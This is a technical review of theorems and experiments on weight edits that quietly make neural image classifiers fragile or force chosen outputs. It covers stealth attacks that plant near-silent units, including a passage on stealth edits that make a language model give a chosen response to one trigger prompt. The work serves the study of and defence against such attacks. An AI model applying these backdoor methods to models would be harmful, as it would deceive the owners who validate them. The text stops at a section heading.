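The attacker first needs a pattern of pixel changes v that is orthogonal to x₀, which means that the products of each entry of v and the matching pixel value add up to zero. No entry of v may be larger than 1 in size, and all but one should be exactly 1 or −1. Such a pattern always exists, and the attacker can find it by splitting the pixels into two groups whose sums are as nearly equal as possible, then giving one group +1 and the other −1. Any remaining difference is no larger than the smallest nonzero pixel value in the heavier group,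 because otherwise moving that pixel to the other group would bring the sums closer. Shrinking that pixel's entry in v therefore removes the difference. For the pixel values 0.6 and 0.2, this gives v = (1/3, −1). The earlier edit, which added 2 and −6 to the weights, was six times this pattern.

The attacker then compares each hidden unit's output weights for "dog" and "cat". If the dog weight is larger, the attacker adds δv to the unit's row in the first matrix, and if the cat weight is larger, the attacker subtracts it. No weight changes by more than δ. The added terms cancel on x₀ in every row, so every hidden unit receives the same input as before, and the cat keeps exactly the same scores, label and margin.

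On the altered picture x₀ + εv, the terms no longer cancel. Each hidden unit's input shifts by εδ times the sum of the squares of v's entries, which is at least

εδ(n − 1)

because at least n − 1 of those squares equal 1. (The preprint at one point gives n − 1 as a bound on the length of v instead of its square, a slip that does not affect the result.) For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.001, a single pixel contributes only 0.00003 to the shift, but all 3,072 together contribute about 0.096. The signs ensure that units favouring "dog" receive more input and units favouring "cat" receive less, so no unit's shift can help the cat.

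A ReLU unit may not pass on the whole shift. If its input was well below zero, its output stays at zero, and a downward shift cannot take its output below zero. But if its output was above some level b, the output changes by at least the smaller of the shift and b. The theorem assumes that a fraction η of the hidden units are above b on x₀. Moving to the altered picture could switch some of these units off before the edit has any effect. However, a unit's original input on x₀ is the average of its original inputs on x₀ + εv and x₀ − εv, so each of these units is still above b on at least one of those two pictures. At least half of them are therefore above b on the same picture, and the attacker chooses the sign of v that gives that picture.

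At least ηN/2 units therefore contribute. If each one's dog and cat weights differ by more than c (a constant here, not a label), each lowers the cat's lead over the dog by more than c · min(εδ(n − 1), b). If that lead was below A on the altered picture before the edit, the dog now scores higher whenever

N > 2A / ( min(εδ(n − 1), b) · c · η )

The theorem has four conditions:

- The original network classifies x₀ correctly.
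- No two scores differ by A or more on any picture within a distance a of x₀, where a is larger than ε.
- For every hidden unit and every pair of labels, the unit's two output weights differ by more than c.
- At least a fraction η of the hidden units have outputs above b on x₀.

### How wide is wide enough?

With the values above and A = 10, b = 0.1, c = 0.01 and η = 0.5, the formula gives about 41,500 hidden units. The first matrix alone would have 127 million weights, more than 50 times as many as the largest layers of VGG19. Halving δ doubles the required width to 83,000, but doubling δ reduces it only to 40,000, because the shift then exceeds b and only b of it can be used in the proof. A matters more than δ. It is only an upper bound on the cat's lead on the altered picture, so if that lead is below 1 instead of 10, about 4,150 units are enough.

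The condition on c is the least realistic. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) describes the standard initialisation for such a network, which uses random output weights with a typical size of 1/√N. For 41,500 units that is about 0.005, so a difference of 0.01 between one unit's weights for "cat" and "dog" would be unusually large, and the theorem requires a difference that large for every unit. With that many units, at least one will almost certainly have nearly equal weights for the two labels. The smallest difference also shrinks faster than 1/N as the layer gets wider. At realistic values of the other constants, a network with random output weights would therefore not satisfy the formula at any width.

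This problem comes from how the theorem is stated. The units' contributions add up, so the average difference among the contributing units matters, not the smallest. For random weights the average is about 1.13/√N, and using it in the same calculation gives roughly 135,000 hidden units. Training changes the output weights, so this figure only indicates the scale.

Yu and colleagues defend the conditions on c and b by arguing that one can treat a trained network's weights as random values. This argument has limits, because Montanari and Wu (2023) proved in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* that two-layer networks with random weights have adversarial examples whatever their width. If trained weights were random in every respect, the network would already have little robustness for an attacker to remove.

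The preprint concludes that the adversarial rate is above 1 − ε/a, but this holds only if the original robustness radius was at least a, which none of the conditions ensures. For a picture with an original radius of 0.1, ε = 8/255 gives a rate of at least 0.69. The proof also allows altered pixel values below 0 or above 1. An attacker can avoid these by setting v to zero wherever a pixel is within ε of either limit, and n then counts only the remaining pixels. This reduces n slightly for most photographs but greatly for MNIST digits, where most pixels are pure black.

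The attacker can use any weights close enough to the constructed ones, because the scores change continuously with the weights. Yu and colleagues conclude that adversarial parameters are in a certain sense inevitable. Under Theorem 4.1, they are inevitable in a network that is wide enough for its own values of A, b, c and η.

### How small can the change be?

Theorem 4.1 gives a sufficient condition, so narrower networks may have adversarial parameters too. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, proved a necessary condition. Any weight change that alters the answer on a fixed input must have a straight-line length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of at least

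margin / (√2 · L)

where L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. In an attack on robustness, the fixed input is the altered picture, since that is the one whose label changes. An edit that makes x₀ fragile must therefore satisfy this bound for at least one picture in the ball around it.

The bound is low in practice. Evans and Tanner tested it on one image and an 18-layer network, ResNet18, in which they had planted a backdoor that pruning (setting some weights to zero) activates. The margin was 2.55 and their estimate of L was about 564, so the minimum length is 0.0032. Spread evenly over the network's roughly 11 million weights, that is about one millionth per weight. The label changed when pruning had moved the weights by 0.091, 29 times the minimum, though pruning is not designed to find the smallest change that works. The necessary condition excludes only minute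 edits and the sufficient condition covers only very wide networks, so neither shows whether such a change exists for a network of ordinary size and a budget of a few percent.

Evans and Tanner also derived the smallest change to a single layer that produces a given change in the output on one input. Each row of that change is proportional to the list of numbers the layer receives for that input. An attacker who must keep the answer on x₀ cannot use this direction in the first layer, because the change has to cancel out on x₀ and can then act only through the small difference between x₀ and x₀ + εv. In this construction, if the pixel values average 0.5, a weight change of a given size could shift a hidden unit about 0.5/ε ≈ 16 times as far on x₀ without this requirement as it can on x₀ + εv with it.

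### Adding up small changes over many layers

Theorem 4.3 uses depth instead of width. L now stands for the number of hidden layers. Each hidden layer has as many units as there are pixel values, and the network has no biases. The attacker may change every weight matrix, but each row of each change must be orthogonal to the activations (unit outputs) that x₀ produces in the previous layer. Every layer's activations on x₀ then stay the same, so the edit changes neither the scores on x₀ nor which units are on.

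Such changes are easy to find because x₀ imposes only one equation on each row. The preprint counts more equations and assumes that the width is much greater than the depth. The proof does not need that assumption, which would exclude some of the very deep networks that the theorem is about.

The numerator of the approximate radius, the score gap on x₀, is now fixed, so the attacker has to enlarge the denominator, the size of the gap's gradient. As long as the same units are on, the gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. For two matrices W₁ and W₂ with changes Q₁ and Q₂, the product becomes

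(W₂ + Q₂)(W₁ + Q₁) = W₂W₁ + Q₂W₁ + W₂Q₁ + Q₂Q₁

Choosing a sign for each of Q₁ and Q₂ gives four possible edits, all of which cancel on x₀ and stay within the budget. The terms of the gradient may partly cancel each other for some choices of signs, but the squared size of the gradient, averaged over all four choices, equals the sum of the squared sizes of its four terms. At least one choice must therefore reach or exceed that sum. The same argument works for any number of layers, so some choice of signs increases the squared size of the gradient by at least the sum of what each layer's change would add alone. Each extra layer adds another term to that sum.

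How much a layer adds depends on three things: how strongly the score gap responds to the layer's activations, how strongly the activations of the layer before respond to the pixels, and an angle. The angle matters because a pixel has to move those activations in some direction other than that of the activations themselves; a change that cancels on x₀ would otherwise cancel on its neighbours too. Let k be the product of the lower limits on these three quantities, and let A now be an upper limit on the squared gradient of any one score. To leave at most a fraction ρ of the robustness measure, it is enough to have

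L ≥ 1 + 4A(1 − ρ) / (ρδ²k²)

With A = 1, δ = 0.01, k = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives about 40,000 layers. The measure is the square of the approximate radius in straight-line distance, so halving the measure lowers the radius by only 29%. Halving the radius would take about 120,000 layers. The number of layers also depends strongly on k. At k = 0.1, just halving the measure would take 4 million layers.

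Much of the 40,000-layer figure comes from the proof, which bounds each hidden layer's contribution using changes to only one row of the matrix. An attacker could make the same change in the row of every active unit, choosing signs so that the effects add up. In a layer of 3,072 units, half of them active, this would multiply the layer's guaranteed contribution by 1,536. With the same constants, two layers would then be enough. The constants are generous, since k = 1 requires the score gap to respond strongly to every unit, but the 40,000-layer figure clearly doesn't measure how hard the attack is.

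The printed conditions also contain an error. One of them sets a minimum for how strongly each *unit* responds to the pixels, so a single unit that is off on x₀ would violate it, because that unit does not respond at all. The proof uses the response of a whole layer to one *pixel*. Restating the condition that way fixes the error and allows inactive units.

An experiment by Evans and Tanner gives some support to the idea that the weight change can be spread across layers. They retrained a ten-layer linear network, 32 units wide, to change its answer on one training point, with a penalty on the size of the weight change. The total change became smaller as they allowed more layers to change. The experiment forced a wrong answer in a small network without ReLUs, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not test the theorem.

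A more basic limitation is that Theorem 4.3 bounds the approximate radius, not the true one. Theorem 4.1 constructs an actual adversarial example, but Theorem 4.3 shows only that the margin falls steeply at x₀, and the steep part may be very short. For example, if the margin starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 100 over a distance of 0.001, it drops by only 0.1.

### Attacking all inputs needs unused directions

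A whole-distribution attack must preserve the answers on all images, so the same construction needs changes that cancel on all of them at once. Theorem 4.2 assumes that the images occupy fewer than n − m dimensions, where m is the number of labels. For CIFAR-10, this means that all images must lie in a flat subspace of fewer than 3,062 dimensions. There are then at least m directions orthogonal to every image and to each other, and the attacker assigns one to each label. The edit adds all m patterns to the first weight matrix, each at a strength of δ/m. Every image keeps its exact scores, so accuracy does not change at all. Moving a cat picture along the "cat" direction raises another label's score above the cat's. (The printed edit has the wrong sign and would make the cat's score rise relative to the other label's. Reversing it fixes the proof.)

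The guarantee covers only half of the inputs, because the attacker now has to choose one sign for each label's direction. Every cat picture has enough active units on at least one side, but that side is not the same for every picture, so the better choice covers at least half of the cats. Yu and colleagues derive from this an adversarial rate of at least 1 − 0.5/θ, where θ is the original adversarial accuracy. This bound is 0.5 for a perfectly robust network. For their own VGG19 and ResNet56, more than half of the inputs already failed before the weights were changed (adversarial accuracies were 45% and 49%), so the bound is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. In the abstract of their 2023 conference paper, Yu and colleagues report a stronger result, a proof that "nearly perfect" adversarial parameters exist, both when the budget limits the size of each change and when it limits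 the number of weights changed.

The width condition in Theorem 4.2 is

N > 2A / ( min(εδ/m, b) · c · η )

which gives about 1.3 billion hidden units for the same numbers and ten labels. Sharing the budget among the labels accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about 3,000 arises because the proof uses directions of length 1, to allow for the possibility that the only unused directions involve a single pixel each. If the unused directions are spread evenly over all pixels, the attacker can scale them up until their entries are close to 1 or −1, and about 415,000 units are enough.

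Real images probably don't leave any direction completely unused, although Yu and colleagues consider it clear that MNIST and CIFAR-10 do. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions contain 95% of the variation among CIFAR-10 images. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%, so an edit along them would change the scores slightly. The network might well remain accurate, but the proof requires exact cancellation.

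A network may be fragile along unused directions without any attack. In ordinary training, each update to a first-layer row is a weighted sum of training images. If all the images lie in a flat subspace, no update changes the part of the weights orthogonal to it, so that part keeps its random starting values. Melamed and colleagues proved that moving along a single direction outside the subspace can then change the network's answer on any image within it, though the step size depends on the image. Their proof covers two-layer networks with two labels and fixed output weights, and requires many more unused directions than hidden units. With 3,072 pixel values, it covers at most eight hidden units. They attribute this limit to the method of proof, and found the same fragility in experiments with deeper networks.

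They also showed that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, reduce this fragility. Adversarial training should reduce it too, because PGD moves the training images out of the subspace, so the updates also change the part of the weights they would otherwise leave unchanged. The edit in Theorem 4.2 would reintroduce the kind of weakness that adversarial training removes.

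Theorem 4.4 applies the depth argument to all inputs. The changes must cancel on every image in every layer, so the activations in each layer must also leave some directions unused. They may not do so even if the images lie in a flat subspace, because each ReLU layer bends the space it receives. The theorem also uses an unusual measure of robustness, the average squared margin divided by the average squared gradient. A few inputs can dominate this measure. If an edit makes the gradient 100 times as large on 1% of the images and changes nothing else, the measure falls by 99%, although the other 99% of the images are as robust as before. Yu and colleagues state that they could not prove the same result for the average approximate radius, which they used in their experiments.

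The theorems for one input avoid the problem of unused directions, since a single picture leaves n − 1 directions free, but they do not protect any other picture. In Theorem 4.1, the edit shifts each hidden unit's input on another image y by δ times the difference between y's pixel sums over the two groups. If those sums differ by 96, out of a total of about 1,500, the edit can push the unmodified y towards "dog" as strongly as it pushes the adversarial example. If the sums are equal, y keeps its scores, but the edit pushes y + εv just as strongly, so another picture of a cat may become fragile too.

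## What keeps the other inputs correct and robust?

The edit in Theorem 4.1 leaves the chosen picture's scores unchanged because the added weights cancel on it. An attacker can preserve the network's answers on other pictures by choosing added weights that cancel on them too. This doesn't guarantee their robustness, which depends on how the edit affects the network throughout the ball around each picture.

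### Cancelling on the protected inputs

If the attacker changes a layer's weight matrix by ΔW, the layer's output on an input with activations z changes by ΔW·z. When ΔW·z = 0, all the scores for that input stay the same.

To leave a layer's output exactly unchanged on several inputs, the attacker must make each row of ΔW orthogonal to all their activations. If the layer receives 512 numbers, protecting 100 images leaves at least 412 independent directions for each row. Protecting 512 images with linearly independent activations leaves none, so ΔW must be zero.

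Convolutional layers can leave much less room for such edits, because they apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image. Evans and Tanner treat such a layer as an ordinary matrix acting on a list of patches, one per position, so each patch adds a condition that the edit must meet. The counts below are this report's own calculations. A typical first layer for CIFAR-10 has filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 weights, and applies each filter at 1,024 positions. A single photograph almost certainly contains 27 independent patches, so no change to that layer cancels exactly on even one photograph. The largest layers of VGG19 have 4,608 weights per filter, and in the usual CIFAR-10 version the final ones work on a grid of only 2 × 2 positions. Each image adds at most four conditions there, so an edit can cancel exactly on 1,151 images.

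Exact cancellation is more than the attacker needs, since a correct answer survives any shift smaller than its margin. But it is the easiest case to calculate, and Evans and Tanner give a formula for it. Suppose the attacker wants certain outputs on a list of inputs. Let Z be a matrix with one column per input, holding the activations that the layer receives. Let D be a matrix with one column per input, holding the required change in the layer's result. The columns of D for protected inputs are zero. The smallest change that works, in straight-line length, is

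ΔW = D Z†

Here Z† is the pseudoinverse of Z, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that have none.

The rank of ΔW (the number of independent directions on which it acts) is at most the number of altered inputs, and at most the rank of Z. To alter one input, the attacker therefore needs only a rank-one change, in which every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. That list is the part of the target's activations that no combination of the protected inputs' activations can reproduce. If that part is zero, any change that has no effect on the protected inputs also has no effect on the target, so the task has no exact solution. The formula then gives a least-squares compromise that does not exactly produce the desired outputs.

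To find D, the attacker has to work backwards from the desired scores to the layer's result. Evans and Tanner therefore assume that the map from the layer to the scores is locally invertible. A ReLU meets this assumption where its input is positive both before and after the change, because it then outputs its input unchanged. Pooling, which replaces a small window of values with their maximum or average, discards information and has no inverse. The attacker can instead fill the window with the pooled value, and the formula then gives a change that works but may not be the smallest. The assumption is needed only for altering the target, because cancellation on the protected inputs works whatever the later layers compute.

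Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. The formula gave the minimum weight change needed to change the answer on one point as 0.42 in the first layer and 0.10 in the fourth. They also trained one layer at a time to change that answer while moving the weights as little as possible, without requiring the answers on other points to stay the same. Every successful change was larger than the predicted minimum, the closest by about 6% (0.110 against 0.104).

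### The price of protection

Protection costs little when the target and the protected input have very different activations, and a great deal when they are similar. Suppose a layer receives two numbers and the attacker wants to raise one unit's input by a on a target with activations (1, 0). The formula gives these results (worked out here):

| Protected activations | Added weights | Size of the change |
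|---|---|---|
| none | (a, 0) | a |
| (1, 1) | (a, −a) | 1.41a |
| (1, 0.1) | (a, −10a) | about 10a |

The size of the weight change is *a* divided by the sine of the angle between the two lists of activations. This angle is 45° in the second row and about 6° in the third.

The attacker could accept an inexact solution. Evans and Tanner describe one that ignores the directions in which the activations barely vary, because those directions make the exact change so large. In the last row, this would reduce the size of the change from 10a to about 0.5a. But the unit's input would then rise by about a/2 on both the target and the protected input, so the change would no longer affect only the target.

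The size of the weight change therefore depends on which layer the attacker edits. Two photographs with similar pixels may have quite different activations in later layers, where the attacker can separate them with a small change. When Evans and Tanner changed only one layer at a time in their ten-layer linear network, while preserving the other points' labels, the first layer needed the largest change.

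In the first layer, an attack on robustness is harder because the edit must affect the altered picture but not the nearly identical original. The factor of 16 estimated earlier for Theorem 4.1 is an example of this difficulty.

The proof of the formula also explains why testing on ordinary images cannot reveal such an edit. Evans and Tanner write every exact solution as D Z† + Q, where Q is any matrix with QZ = 0. They set Q to zero because a nonzero Q makes the change larger without affecting any input on the list. An attack on robustness, however, relies on Q. If Z lists only unmodified images and all their outputs must stay the same, D is zero, so the whole edit is Q. However large Q is, it leaves the scores on every listed image unchanged and affects only images that are not on the list.

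### Why robustness is harder

Protecting an input's robustness means protecting every point in the ball around it. Suppose a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔW·z = 0 for activations z and ΔW·(z + d) = 0 for every small d. Subtracting gives ΔW·d = 0 for small steps in every direction, which is possible only if ΔW is zero. In the first layer, where the activations are the pixels, no nonzero weight change can therefore preserve the layer's weighted sums throughout a ball. The attacker can still preserve the input's robustness if its margin is large enough to absorb the disturbance, or if the disturbance passes through a unit that outputs zero throughout the ball.

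An input's spare margin is the smallest margin anywhere in the ε-ball around it. If a protected dog picture has a margin of 3.0 and the smallest margin in its ball is 1.0, the picture stays robust after any weight edit that lowers margins in the ball by less than 1.0.

In a linear classifier, a weight edit whose effects cancel out on both the target and a protected input can break the target and spare the other only if the target already had the smaller radius. An input's radius is its margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The edit leaves both margins unchanged but increases that sum, so both radii shrink by the same factor. For example, halving radii of 0.04 and 0.10 gives 0.02 and 0.05, so at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) only the input with the smaller radius breaks.

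For nonlinear networks, Evans and Tanner's theorem guarantees that a weight change shorter than margin / (√2 · L) won't alter the prediction for a picture, where L is again the limit on how fast the scores change with the weights. If the change is shorter than the smallest value of this expression in a ball of pictures, every prediction in the ball stays the same. When the size of a weight change is measured by the largest change to any one weight, the theorem gives margin / (2L) instead, with L defined using that same measure.

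The guarantee covers only tiny edits. In the ResNet18 example, the limit was 0.0032. If the network's 11 million weights were each about 0.01 in size, changing all of them by 2% would make an edit of length 0.66, about 200 times the limit. Evans and Tanner consider the earlier bounds in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) far less precise than their own exact single-layer formula, because those bounds assume the worst case in each layer.

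An edit beyond the limit may still be harmless. Pruning 12% of the weights moved them by 0.0135, about four times the limit, but left the image's margin unchanged at 2.55. At 16%, the weights had moved 23 times the limit and the margin was 1.23. However, pruning doesn't target a particular image as an attacker's edit does. The available bounds can't establish whether a protected image stays robust under a realistic edit, so its robustness has to be measured with PGD.

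### A unit that stays silent

A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so an edit that acts through one can change the network's outputs in one region of input space without changing them at all in another. A small example, constructed for this report, shows how this differs from a linear edit.

Suppose a network receives two inputs, x₀ = (1, 0, 0) and x₁ = (1, 1, 0). Its score is the first coordinate, and its answer is correct when the score is positive. Both inputs have a score of 1 and a robustness radius of 1. The attacker wants to make x₀ fragile and protect x₁ when each input coordinate can change by at most ε = 0.3.

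The linear edit subtracts 3 times the third coordinate from the score. That coordinate is zero in both inputs, so both keep their score of 1. But a change of size r can now lower the score by r through the first coordinate and by 3r through the third. The radius of both inputs falls to 1/4, below ε, so the edit makes x₁ fragile as well as x₀.

The other edit subtracts 3·ReLU(third − second). At x₀, the difference and the unit's output are both zero. A change of size r can raise the third coordinate and lower the second, making the difference 2r. The score then falls to 1 − r − 6r, so the radius is 1/7. At x₁, the difference starts at −1, and a change of 0.3 can raise it only to −0.4. The unit therefore outputs zero everywhere within ε of x₁, and the edit leaves every score there unchanged. The unit can become active only after a change of more than 0.5, and the score reaches zero at 4/7.

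| | Original score | Linear edit | ReLU edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at x₀ and at x₁ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Radius at x₀ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Radius at x₁ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Robust at ε = 0.3 | both | neither | only x₁ |

If coordinates had to stay between 0 and 1, like pixel values, the second coordinate of x₀ could not go below zero. The radius of x₀ after the ReLU edit would then be 0.25, still below ε.

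The attacker can also raise the unit's threshold so that the approximate radius doesn't reveal the edit. With 3·ReLU(third − second − 0.1), the unit outputs zero at x₀ and at inputs close to it, so the gradient at x₀ is unchanged and the approximate radius is still 1. But the true radius is 1.3/7, or about 0.19.

The example generalises. Suppose the attacker can add a unit that computes ReLU(a·x − b) from the pixels, where a is a list of weights and b a threshold. A change within ε can raise a·x by at most ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The unit does what the attacker wants if

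- a·x₀ ≤ b, so it is silent on the chosen input
- a·x₀ + ε‖a‖₁ > b, so some change within ε activates it
- a·y + ε‖a‖₁ ≤ b for every protected input y, so it is silent throughout their balls.

The last two conditions together require a·x₀ to be larger than a·y for every protected y, and a suitable threshold exists for any list a that achieves this. By a standard result about separating points with a plane, the attacker can find such a unit exactly when x₀ is not a weighted average of the protected inputs. If the protected inputs in the example were (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), x₀ would lie halfway between them and no single unit could isolate it. A photograph is very unlikely to be an exact weighted average of other photographs.

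This report derives this criterion itself, and the criterion leaves out two practical limits. First, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which may rule out the change that would activate the unit. Second, the outgoing weights may have to be very large. If a·x₀ exceeds the largest a·y by a gap g, the unit's output within the ball around x₀ is at most g. To overcome a margin m on the altered picture, the attacker then needs outgoing weights that lower the margin by at least m/g per unit of output, so the weights must grow as the gap shrinks.

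An attacker who can change each weight by only a few percent cannot create a unit that is silent around the protected inputs and active near the target. But the network may already have such units, and the attacker can change the weights that carry their outputs to the next layer. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Tyukin and colleagues found that on average only about 9 of the 128 activations in a late layer were nonzero for any one image. The weights that carry the other 119 or so forward have no effect on the network's output for that image, or for nearby images as long as those units stay silent. With many protected images, fewer units are silent for all of them.

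### Stealth attacks

Tyukin and colleagues' stealth attack uses a near-silent unit to force a chosen output on one trigger image while leaving the outputs on the owner's secret validation set unchanged. It aims to cause a wrong answer and does not target robustness. The idea first appeared in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020), which noted that a ReLU unit can leave the validation outputs exactly unchanged.

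The attacker works with the features of an image, meaning the activations in a late layer, and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a target image and a random direction in feature space.
2. Search by gradient steps for a trigger, an image whose features lie a set distance from the target's features in roughly that direction.
3. Add a ReLU unit that measures how far an image's features lie in the trigger's direction, with a threshold just short of the trigger.
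4. Connect the unit's output to the class that the network should give for the trigger.

In the experiments, the threshold was 95% of the way from the target's features to the trigger's. The unit stays inactive for any image whose features don't reach that far in that direction. The attacker never sees the validation images, and relies on the fact that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to most others, so few images are likely to lie far out in the chosen direction.

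Tyukin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the attack's probability of success. The bound rises with the number of feature dimensions and falls with the number of validation images. It also depends heavily on how closely the search can match the features the attacker wants. For 200 dimensions and 2,500 validation images, the guaranteed probability is 96% if the search's error is 1% of the intended distance and 10.5% if the error is 5%. At 10%, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. If the validation images are random and their features are not too concentrated, another theorem raises the guarantee to 99% at an error of 5% and 89% at an error of 10%.

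The attack worked much better in practice than these bounds suggest. On MNIST, the search missed by 18% to 44%, well outside the range where the first bound is useful, yet none of the 2,475 validation images activated the added unit in any of the 20 attempts. The original network gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as their target images, so most triggers were not already adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, 13 of 20 attempts succeeded, and in the other seven, at least one of the 1,000 validation images activated the unit.

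The attacker can also overwrite an existing unit, which keeps the network's structure unchanged. Tyukin and colleagues chose the unit with the smallest outgoing weights, and the attack succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on MNIST. A late layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 128 units. Removing any one of 85 of them did not change the network's performance on the validation set, and removing any one of the other 43 changed fewer than 3% of the answers.

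Unlike a single-sample attack, this edit uses large new weights, because the unit's input exceeds its threshold by very little even on the trigger. With the MNIST settings, the formulas give incoming weights with a length of about 3,000 divided by the radius of the region that contains the features. Such an edit is unlikely to stay within a limit of a few percent change per weight.

The trigger also has no fixed limit on its distance from the target image. The CIFAR-10 triggers looked very similar to their targets, but the MNIST triggers were noticeably different. Tyukin and colleagues left open how to find triggers closer to their targets. To turn the method into a single-sample attack, the attacker would have to search only within distance ε of the target and check that the unit stays inactive on the target.

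The third difference concerns the protected inputs. Tyukin and colleagues checked that the unit was inactive on the validation images, but they did not check slightly altered copies, and their results give reason to doubt that it would stay inactive on those. On CIFAR-10, the search moved an image's features by about half the radius of the feature region while barely changing the picture. The gap the design leaves between the protected features and the threshold is only about a twentieth of that distance. A similar search starting from a protected image might well activate the unit, and the attack would then have preserved the image's answer but not its robustness. Adversarial training might make features harder to move, but these experiments did not test that.

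Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, applied the same design to language models. They overwrote one unit in a chosen block so that it responded to the features of a single prompt, and used its output to produce the response they wanted. They contrasted this with ROME and MEMIT, two methods for changing facts stored in a language model. Those methods make linear changes, so each edit also alters the internal representation of every other input, as the linear edit in the worked example did. They found that how well an edit can single out one prompt depends on the intrinsic dimension of the features, a measure of how many directions the features effectively occupy.

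These models also normalise their features, which places them on a sphere or a stretched version of one. This helps the attacker because no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it, so by the criterion above, a threshold can separate any prompt from all prompts with different features. However, the activation functions in many language models are only close to zero for negative inputs, so the unit does not switch off completely. Sutton and colleagues point out that there is no standard measure of a small change to a text, so the robustness radius has no direct counterpart for text.

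### Why a whole label is a harder target

A single-sample attack has fewer conditions to satisfy than an attack on a label, because the definition by Yu and colleagues doesn't require the other inputs to stay correct or robust. But a label would be harder to attack even if both attacks had to protect the same inputs.

A linear edit can make other inputs fragile because it works in both directions. Suppose no image has a component along a direction v, and the attacker edits the first layer so that moving a cat along v turns it into a dog. Moving a dog the opposite way then tends to turn it into a cat. Unmodified images keep their scores, but the dogs are now fragile along with the cats. To keep the dogs robust, the attacker needs dogs with a large enough margin, or units that are active near cats and inactive near dogs.

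A single silent unit is unlikely to be enough for a whole label. It would have to be silent on every cat image but activate after a small change to any of them, and it would have to stay silent throughout the ball around every other image. By the conditions above, a·x must then be higher for every cat than for any other image, and all the cats must lie within ε‖a‖₁ of the threshold. This means a weighted sum of pixels would have to separate cats from everything else, which is unrealistic for photographs. Such a unit is more plausible in a late layer, where training has already separated the classes. Otherwise, the attacker needs several units, each covering some of the cats, and each additional unit increases the risk that one will activate near a protected image.

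Keeping cat images correctly classified can be harder than protecting the other labels. If an attacker subtracts a constant from the cat score, the margin for an image of any other label can only rise or stay the same, both at the image and everywhere around it. The other labels therefore keep all their accuracy and robustness. Lowering the last layer's weights for "cat" has a similar effect, because the activations they multiply are never negative after a ReLU.

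The cats, however, have different margins. Suppose a change within ε can lower any cat's margin by 0.8, and three cats have margins of 0.9, 1.5 and 3.0, so all three are robust. Subtracting 1.0 from the cat score leaves margins of −0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. The first cat is now misclassified, the second is correct but fragile, and the third is still robust. No single constant can make all three fragile and keep them correct, because that requires margins between 0 and 0.8, and theirs differ by up to 2.1. For one chosen cat, a suitable constant always exists, but it may make other cats misclassified or fragile.

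A successful single-label attack therefore has to either lower each cat image's margin by an amount that suits that image, or keep the margins the same and make them fall faster as each image is perturbed. Either way, the edit's effect must depend on the image. A direct attack is easier because it doesn't need to keep the cats correctly classified, so the attacker can subtract any large enough constant from their margins.

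## What have experiments on one input or one label shown?

In their March 2022 preprint, Yu and colleagues made 100 images fragile, one at a time, and made two networks misclassify almost every aeroplane. Neither test shows that an attacker can make one image or one label fragile while other images stay robust. The single-image test measured only the chosen image, and the aeroplane test made the networks misclassify images outright instead of leaving them correctly classified but fragile.

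### One image at a time

Yu and colleagues used VGG19 and ResNet56 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They took 100 test images that the network classified correctly and for which a ten-step PGD search at 8/255 found no adversarial example. They then computed a separate weight edit for each image at each of five budgets.

At a budget of 2%, the edited networks still classified all 100 images correctly, and none of the images was still robust. Both counts stayed the same at every larger budget, on both architectures. The average approximate radius fell as follows:

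| Weight budget δ | VGG19: radius | VGG19: rate | ResNet56: radius | ResNet56: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.078 | 0 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.79 | 0.008 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.87 | 0.008 | 0.86 |
| 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.89 | 0.008 | 0.86 |
| 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 0.86 |

A radius of 0.078 is about 20 brightness levels out of 256, and 0.016 is about four. If the rate were calculated from the number of robust images instead of the radius, it would be 1 in every row.

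Chance doesn't explain the result. Randomly changing each weight by up to 2% lowered adversarial accuracy from 45% to 39% on VGG19 and from 48.5% to 48.0% on ResNet56. At those rates, random changes would have removed robustness on about 13 of the 100 images for VGG19 and about one for ResNet56.

The starting count of 100 robust images is less certain, because ten steps is a short search. In the 2017 tests by Mądry and colleagues, about 8% of the images still classified correctly after seven PGD steps were misclassified after twenty. A few of the 100 images may therefore have been fragile before the weights were changed, but this would hardly affect the result.

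The sample is odd, and Yu and colleagues give no rule for selecting it beyond correctness and robustness. ResNet56's average approximate radius over CIFAR-10 was 0.0194, counting misclassified images as zero. If all its robust images, 49% of the total, had averaged 0.057 as the chosen ones did, the overall average would have been at least 0.028. Either the chosen images had unusually large radii or the two averages were computed differently. Unusually large radii should, if anything, have made the attack harder.

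On VGG19, the 100 robust images had an average approximate radius of 0.078, barely more than the 0.077 average for all images, even though the network misclassified a fifth of the full set. The approximate radius seems to be a poor guide to which VGG19 images PGD can attack successfully.

These results don't show how small a budget would have been enough, because every image failed even at 2%, the smallest budget tested. ResNet56's radius stayed at 0.008 while the budget grew fivefold. Perhaps the training run settled on nearly the same edit each time and used little of the extra budget, but the preprint gives no explanation.

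### Making a network misclassify aeroplanes

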